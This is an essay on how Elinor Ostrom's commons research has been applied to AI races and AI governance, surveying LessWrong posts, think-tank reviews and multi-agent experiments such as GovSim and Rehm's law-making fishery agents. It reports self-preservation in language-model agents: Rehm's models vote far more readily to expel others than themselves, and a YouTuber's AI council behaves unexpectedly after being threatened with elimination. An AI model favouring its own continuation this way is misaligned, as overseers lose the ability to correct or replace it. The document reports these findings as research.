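Ostrom's principle of participation is easier to satisfy for the labs than for the public. Pachocki proposed a rule and Kaplan suggested changes to it within two weeks, so the companies it would bind are helping to write it. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but so far the companies have held most of the discussion. In a fishing village, the people who make the rules go hungry if the rules fail, whereas most of the people at risk from AI are outside the companies. The labs could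 therefore satisfy the principle among themselves and leave nearly everyone else out.

Other parts of the AI industry fit Ostrom's definition better. A chip that is training one model cannot train another, so users of a public computing cluster can run short of computing time just as irrigators can run short of water. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Ostrom's eight principles to computing power, data, open models, shared knowledge and energy, but says little about races. He argues that although copying a dataset does not use it up, the labour needed to host it, document it and defend its licence is scarce.

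## How Ostrom's work arrived

Other writers on AI had used Ostrom's work before Garrido-Merchán. In July 2017 the AI company DeepMind published a paper that drew on her laboratory experiments, and in May 2018 a long account of *Governing the Commons* appeared on LessWrong. Neither was about AI races. The people who brought her work into the field mostly wanted to simulate a shared resource or to learn how people escape a bad equilibrium.

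Some of these papers used Ostrom's cases, experiments or principles, while others may have done little more than cite her book.

### Lawyers and an accountant

On 25 May 2018, the programmer Martin Sustrik posted *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* on LessWrong. In an earlier review of Yudkowsky's book, his main complaint was that it explained bad equilibria very well but proposed no solutions. Yudkowsky had discussed babies with short bowel syndrome, whose doctors were stuck with an inferior treatment. As Sustrik read him, parents could not fix the medical system, but they could notice its mistake and order the right medicine from abroad. Sustrik had sketched some remedies in his review, but he wanted ones backed by evidence, which led him to Ostrom.

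Sustrik drew heavily on Ostrom's work. He explained the herders' game and the fallible official, listed the eight design principles, and retold the story of the Los Angeles groundwater. He also described the fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka, where the fishers launch their nets from two sites about a kilometre and a half apart and follow different rules at each. The harbour side produces the biggest catches, but the rock side is more reliable when fish are scarce. The first haul of the morning is usually the largest and sells for the most. Weather changes the number of hauls in a day, and preparing a net takes so much labour that a simple rota would waste it. Sustrik compared such rules to markets as Friedrich Hayek saw them, because both use more local detail than any planner could collect.

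Sustrik's most useful idea concerned the cost of solving coordination problems. Ostrom had put the cost of the West Basin litigation at about $3 million. Spread over 50 years, like the cost of a dam, that came to $2.50 a year for each acre-foot of water rights, about a hundredth of the price of imported water. Sustrik joked that a reader of Alexander's essay on Moloch would think solving a coordination problem took a black goat and an exorcist. After reading Ostrom, he thought it no more exotic than "hiring a couple of lawyers and an accountant". He added that later projects can be cheaper because people learn from earlier ones, as the producers in Central Basin had.

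The $3 million covered only the litigation. California already had courts that could bind parties who refused to agree and a state agency that could measure the water. Countries in an AI race would first have to create many such institutions, and nobody has estimated what that would cost.

Sustrik also theorized that someone who breaks a rule and has to pay a small fine learns that the monitoring works, and can infer that other people are probably keeping the rule too. Because the fine is small, they learn this for little money. But he also cited a study that raised a difficulty for his theory. Parents at a day-care centre came late more often after the centre began to fine them, and they seemed to treat the fine as a price. An AI company might treat a fine for a late safety report the same way.

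Sustrik also discussed San Bernardino County, which tried to copy the West Basin approach and failed. The county was much larger and may have contained several basins, but Sustrik thought the main cause was that the water users had formed no associations in which to talk. Large pumpers fought small ones, and supporters of development fought opponents of growth. The dispute displaced Watergate from the front pages of the local papers, and in 1974 the litigation stopped. Sustrik wondered whether the same rules might succeed or fail depending on whether people had argued them out for themselves, and said he would love to see an experiment on this. There was already some evidence from the experiment where Moir simply told the players their best joint strategy, which changed their behaviour for only one round.

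His last case came from Gal Oya, an irrigation project in Sri Lanka. Most upstream farmers were Sinhalese and most downstream farmers were Tamil, the officials were notoriously corrupt, and people talked of past murders over water. The project trained organisers, mostly college graduates from farming backgrounds, for six weeks before sending them in. They started by getting farmers to work together on a particular problem, such as a broken gate or a silted channel, rather than by founding an organisation. They helped the farmers choose a representative only after the group had achieved something. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were clearing channels that nobody had maintained for years.

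Outsiders got the cooperation started at Gal Oya, which fits poorly with Sustrik's summary of Ostrom's seventh principle as "No external meddling". Her principle was only that outside governments should not challenge people's right to make their own rules. Sustrik also ended more hopefully than Ostrom would have. He suggested that there might be a way out of any bad equilibrium, whereas she had claimed only that self-government was feasible.

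### What LessWrong made of it

The post was fairly popular, and LessWrong's moderators later curated it, meaning they recommended it to the whole site. The curator praised it for applying the community's abstract ideas to real systems, but wanted to know how far to trust the book. Sustrik answered that Ostrom gave many examples and some light generalisations, with little quantitative data. That is true of much of *Governing the Commons*, but it leaves out the experiments she published two years later.

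Readers then nominated the post for a review of the site's best writing from 2018, and Sustrik used the review to put his argument more bluntly. He thought the Moloch essay and *Inadequate Equilibria* were great introductions but failed to convey how complex these problems are in the real world. In his view, they left readers thinking in simple game-theoretic terms and eventually despairing of escape.

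The post tied for 27th place out of 75 in the results, which the site announced on 24 January 2020. Another of Sustrik's posts, about people who punish those who cooperate, came seventh. Among voters who also used the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research on AI safety, the post about Ostrom tied for 36th. Only 59 people had voted, and the organisers trusted a ranking only to within about ten places, so the difference between the post's two rankings may not be meaningful.

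One reviewer liked the eight features but pointed out that all the examples were relatively small. In the Philippines, irrigation associations compensate their officials with plots at the far end of the canal, so the officials have a reason to get water all the way there. The reviewer asked what the equivalent would be for "global warming or multinational arms races". Sustrik had already commented that, as he understood it, such systems work when everyone knows each other, and that larger ones need groups inside bigger groups. Ostrom had answered part of the question about warming in her 2009 paper for the World Bank. Neither the post nor the discussion included an answer for arms races.

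Sustrik's 2018 post is the earliest known full discussion of Ostrom's book on LessWrong, though somebody may have mentioned her there before. It gave regular readers a chance to hear of her, but it does not mention AI, so any reader worried about an AI race had to make the connection alone. The post did not bring her into the research papers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* came out the following year and does not cite her.

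### Self-organising as a third remedy

On the second route, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a review in 2021 that was about AI races from the start. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum distinguished problems in which everyone's interests roughly coincide from those in which they conflict. Companies that need a common technical platform mostly have to agree on which one to use, but companies in a race may each gain by cutting corners, so agreement alone will not stop them.

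They also distinguished near-term races to build military applications from long-term races to build machines that match or surpass people. The near-term races could shape the long-term ones. Unlike many earlier writers, they did not assume that a race had to be dangerous. A race might bring useful AI sooner, and it becomes dangerous when the developers' interest in speed diverges from everyone else's interest in safety.

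They listed community self-organisation alongside regulation and private markets, much as Ostrom had added self-government to Hardin's two solutions. They suggested mixing the three at different scales, which is close to her idea of polycentric governance. They said any arrangement would also depend on how open developers were about their technology.

Yet neither the institute's announcement nor de Neufville's summary mentions Ostrom. It is unconfirmed whether the full article cites her, so the review is firm evidence only that one of her central ideas had reached this field. The summary also gives no example of AI developers organising themselves, and de Neufville wrote that a great deal of work remained on designing systems for particular AI problems. It is unknown how often the main AI safety organisations cite Ostrom in their later writing on races, and one review is not enough to judge.

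### Apples and a time-out beam

Among these writers, a group that built artificial agents, most of them at DeepMind, used Ostrom's research earliest and most heavily. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues did much more than mention her name in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), and she wrote or co-wrote ten of the paper's 38 references. Other researchers on artificial agents may have used her work earlier.

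Perolat and colleagues started from Ostrom's puzzle of why real communities often manage a resource that game theory predicts they will ruin. Ostrom and her colleagues had studied this in the laboratory with a video game about collecting tokens. Perolat's team built a similar game and replaced the people with software that learned by trial and error.

Twelve agents gather apples on a map. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain. An empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing an apple at each step if there are more than four apples close by, but only a 1 per cent chance if there are one or two. If the agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. In the human version, players could pay a fee to fine one another. The agents instead have a "time-out beam", which removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. Firing it has no penalty except the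 loss of time an agent could have spent gathering.

Each agent tries only to collect more apples for itself. Over thousands of games, the group went through three stages:

- For about 900 games, the agents wandered around picking up whatever they met, and the apples remained plentiful.
- Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map early in each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random.
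- After about 1,500 games, they learned to use the beam on one another. Each hit left fewer agents gathering, so the apples could recover. The group's harvest climbed back to slightly more than its original level.

When the researchers disabled the beam that agents used to knock one another out of the game, the agents often exhausted the apples. With the beam, the apples recovered because the agents kept knocking one another out. The agents had no rules or agreements, so the recovery did not involve anything Ostrom would have called an institution.

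In another version, only one agent had a beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time. This resembles enclosure more than the meadows of Törbel. It fits Ostrom's principle that a commons needs clear boundaries, but she also wanted the people inside them to have a say in the rules.

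The beam also created a new dilemma. Late in training, each agent did better by using it, whatever the others did, but the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained.

Perolat and colleagues acknowledged that their agents could not bargain, try to build a consensus or appeal to local officials, as people do. They asked how much human sophistication was needed, and suggested that trial and error might sometimes be enough. Their experiment supports this suggestion only if the goal does not include a truce.

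The paper was meant as a new kind of model for social science, and it has nothing on races between companies. But two of its authors, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, later wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) with Allan Dafoe, who worked on those races and wrote the 2018 research agenda. So by 2020 Dafoe had co-authors who knew Ostrom's research well.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposed a new field of research into how people and machines can find ways to make all of them better off. It listed four abilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment, and institutions. These overlap heavily with what Ostrom had studied among irrigators, but it is unconfirmed whether the paper credits her. Earlier that year, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) had cited *Governing the Commons*. The book is relevant to that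 paper's research on how agents learn to enforce rules, but the citation alone does not show what the paper drew from it.

### Language models on a lake

Once language models could hold a conversation, researchers could build artificial agents that talked to each other, unlike DeepMind's earlier ones. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund it. Zhijing Jin, one of the paper's lead authors, held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both fund research on AI risk.

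In the fishing version, five agents, all copies of the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. A moderator then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can catch half the fish without shrinking the stock, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic with a pasture or a polluted river instead of a lake.

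Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with every model, for a total of 15 runs per model, and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. An agent could earn at most 120 units in that time without an unfair advantage over the others.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average earnings per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 58.5 |
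| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Earnings of 20 usually mean that the five agents took everything in the first month and had nothing for the rest of the year.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking, those with the better records overused the resource by 22 per cent more. About half of what the agents said in their discussions was negotiation, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below the safe level. Talking had also helped people in Ostrom's laboratory, although GovSim's agents had the advantage of knowing exactly what each of the others had caught.

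The researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The newcomer cut the share of runs that lasted a year from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent and nearly halved average earnings. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Persuasion was their only means of restraining it, because they could not fine it or keep it off the lake.

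Piatti and colleagues mainly blamed the models' poor grasp of consequences. When an agent chose a catch alone, it picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where one tests an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also told the agents the safe limit, so some of the improvement may have come from better information. The Los Angeles water producers had also needed a number they trusted for the safe limit.

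Piatti and colleagues cited *Governing the Commons* and the 1999 *Science* article as evidence that people develop norms from the bottom up. The name of their simulation, GovSim, echoes the book's title. But they did not test Ostrom's design principles, and their low success rates are not evidence against her. GovSim gave its agents free and perfect monitoring and a monthly meeting, but no way to enforce their decisions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisited the same design with its own version of the code.

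### Agents that write their own laws

A September 2026 follow-up, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), added the missing enforcement. Five agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs. Before each vote, the system tested the proposal on a copy of the fishery and showed the agents its likely effects. A law that won a majority bound everyone in later rounds. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move money between agents or expel a member.

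Every agent needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out for good if it could not cover them from its catch or its savings. Rehm used eight models and three lakes. One could always feed all five agents. Another shrank until it could barely do so over the whole game, and the last shrank until it could not. He then compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, and counted the runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving:

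| State of the lake | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, with nothing to spare | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish | 0% | 2.5% |

This is close to a test of Ostrom's principle that people should have a say in their own rules. Rehm decided which groups could legislate, so it also avoids the self-selection that weakened her constitutional conventions. But his evidence is not strong. The improvement in the first row would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only comparison, but he made six. After he corrected for that, a difference of this size would appear about one time in five even if laws had no effect.

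When fish were scarce, the groups mostly failed at the voting stage. They proposed many laws that would have saved the other members by removing one. Across all three lakes, proposals passed only 1.6 per cent of the time when the preview named the member to be removed, compared with 35.4 per cent for limits on catches. Most of the models were also more willing to expel another agent than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, voted for its own expulsion bills 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it named Qwen.

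Rehm then took one law from one of the runs and changed only when it took effect. The law received 8 per cent of the votes when it removed somebody at once, so that the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in some later crisis. A difference remained when the agents could read the full text of the law, even though most of them described the removal correctly in their own words. A vote may be a weaker protection than Ostrom's principle suggests, at least for these agents. The irrigators she studied made rules for neighbours they knew, and could usually guess whom a rule would harm.

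Banishment also had a different purpose in Ostrom's cases. It was the last in a series of penalties for people who kept breaking the rules, whereas Rehm's agents had to consider expelling members who had done nothing wrong. Savings let some groups avoid this. In one version, groups facing the worst shortage started with a common fund of 100 units, which they could share out by passing a law. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Giving the agents more time to reason produced the same success rate, but every successful group in that version survived by removing somebody.

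Rehm also tried a dictator who could enact any valid law without a vote, roughly like Alexander's King of the Lake. The success rate was 15 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent under majority voting, but the difference could be due to chance.

These percentages are not comparable with GovSim's, because Rehm's agents had to eat and the models were different. Whether Rehm cites Ostrom directly is unconfirmed. His experiment is still closer to her subject than GovSim is, because his agents can change the rules and are bound by the rules they make.

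In these experiments, the AI systems are the fishers and the researchers set the size of the lake. The experiments don't test whether AI companies can agree to slow down. The results matter for people who plan to let AI agents share money, computing time or responsibility for decisions. A company worried about its rivals would learn more from West Basin, where the parties had lawyers, customers and something to lose.

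### Treating AI as a commons

Scholars of institutions were already the closest to Ostrom's work. The Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded at Indiana University, still studies polycentric governance, although it is unclear who first applied the idea to AI. At the commons scholars' own conference on 17 June 2025, Kouper, Jolley and colleagues argued in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* that AI can be a private good, a public good or a club good, depending on its context. Members can share a club good, such as a subscription service, without using it up, while keeping others out.

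Inna Kouper works at Indiana University, and her co-authors were at USAID, the American foreign aid agency. They cited Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, who had worked together on knowledge as a shared resource. That work is separate from Ostrom's research on fisheries and canals. Copying a fact does not use it up, so the difficulty is getting people to produce and maintain knowledge.

Other writers reached similar ideas with no confirmed influence from her work. Metagov's *Collective Governance for AI* divides the AI industry into layers and looks for places in each where the people affected could gain some control. Its suggestions include voting for board members, forming a union, proposing a code change and holding a potluck. *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) treats global AI governance as a collective action problem.

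In December 2025, Kostakis and Tympas argued in *AI as commons* for AI that communities control. They opened with an experiment in which the YouTuber PewDiePie set up a council of AI systems that voted on one another's answers. After he told them that he would eliminate any that persistently failed to win votes, they began to behave in ways he had not expected. This is an odd way to introduce community control, because the council's members had no say in the elimination rule.

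Of this group, Garrido-Merchán's 2026 paper most clearly uses Ostrom's findings as well as her vocabulary, because it works through all eight design principles. But he and the other commons writers mostly ask who should own and run AI, while writers on AI races ask how to stop rivals from cutting corners to get ahead. A cooperative that ran its own data centre by all eight principles would not stop the largest companies from racing.
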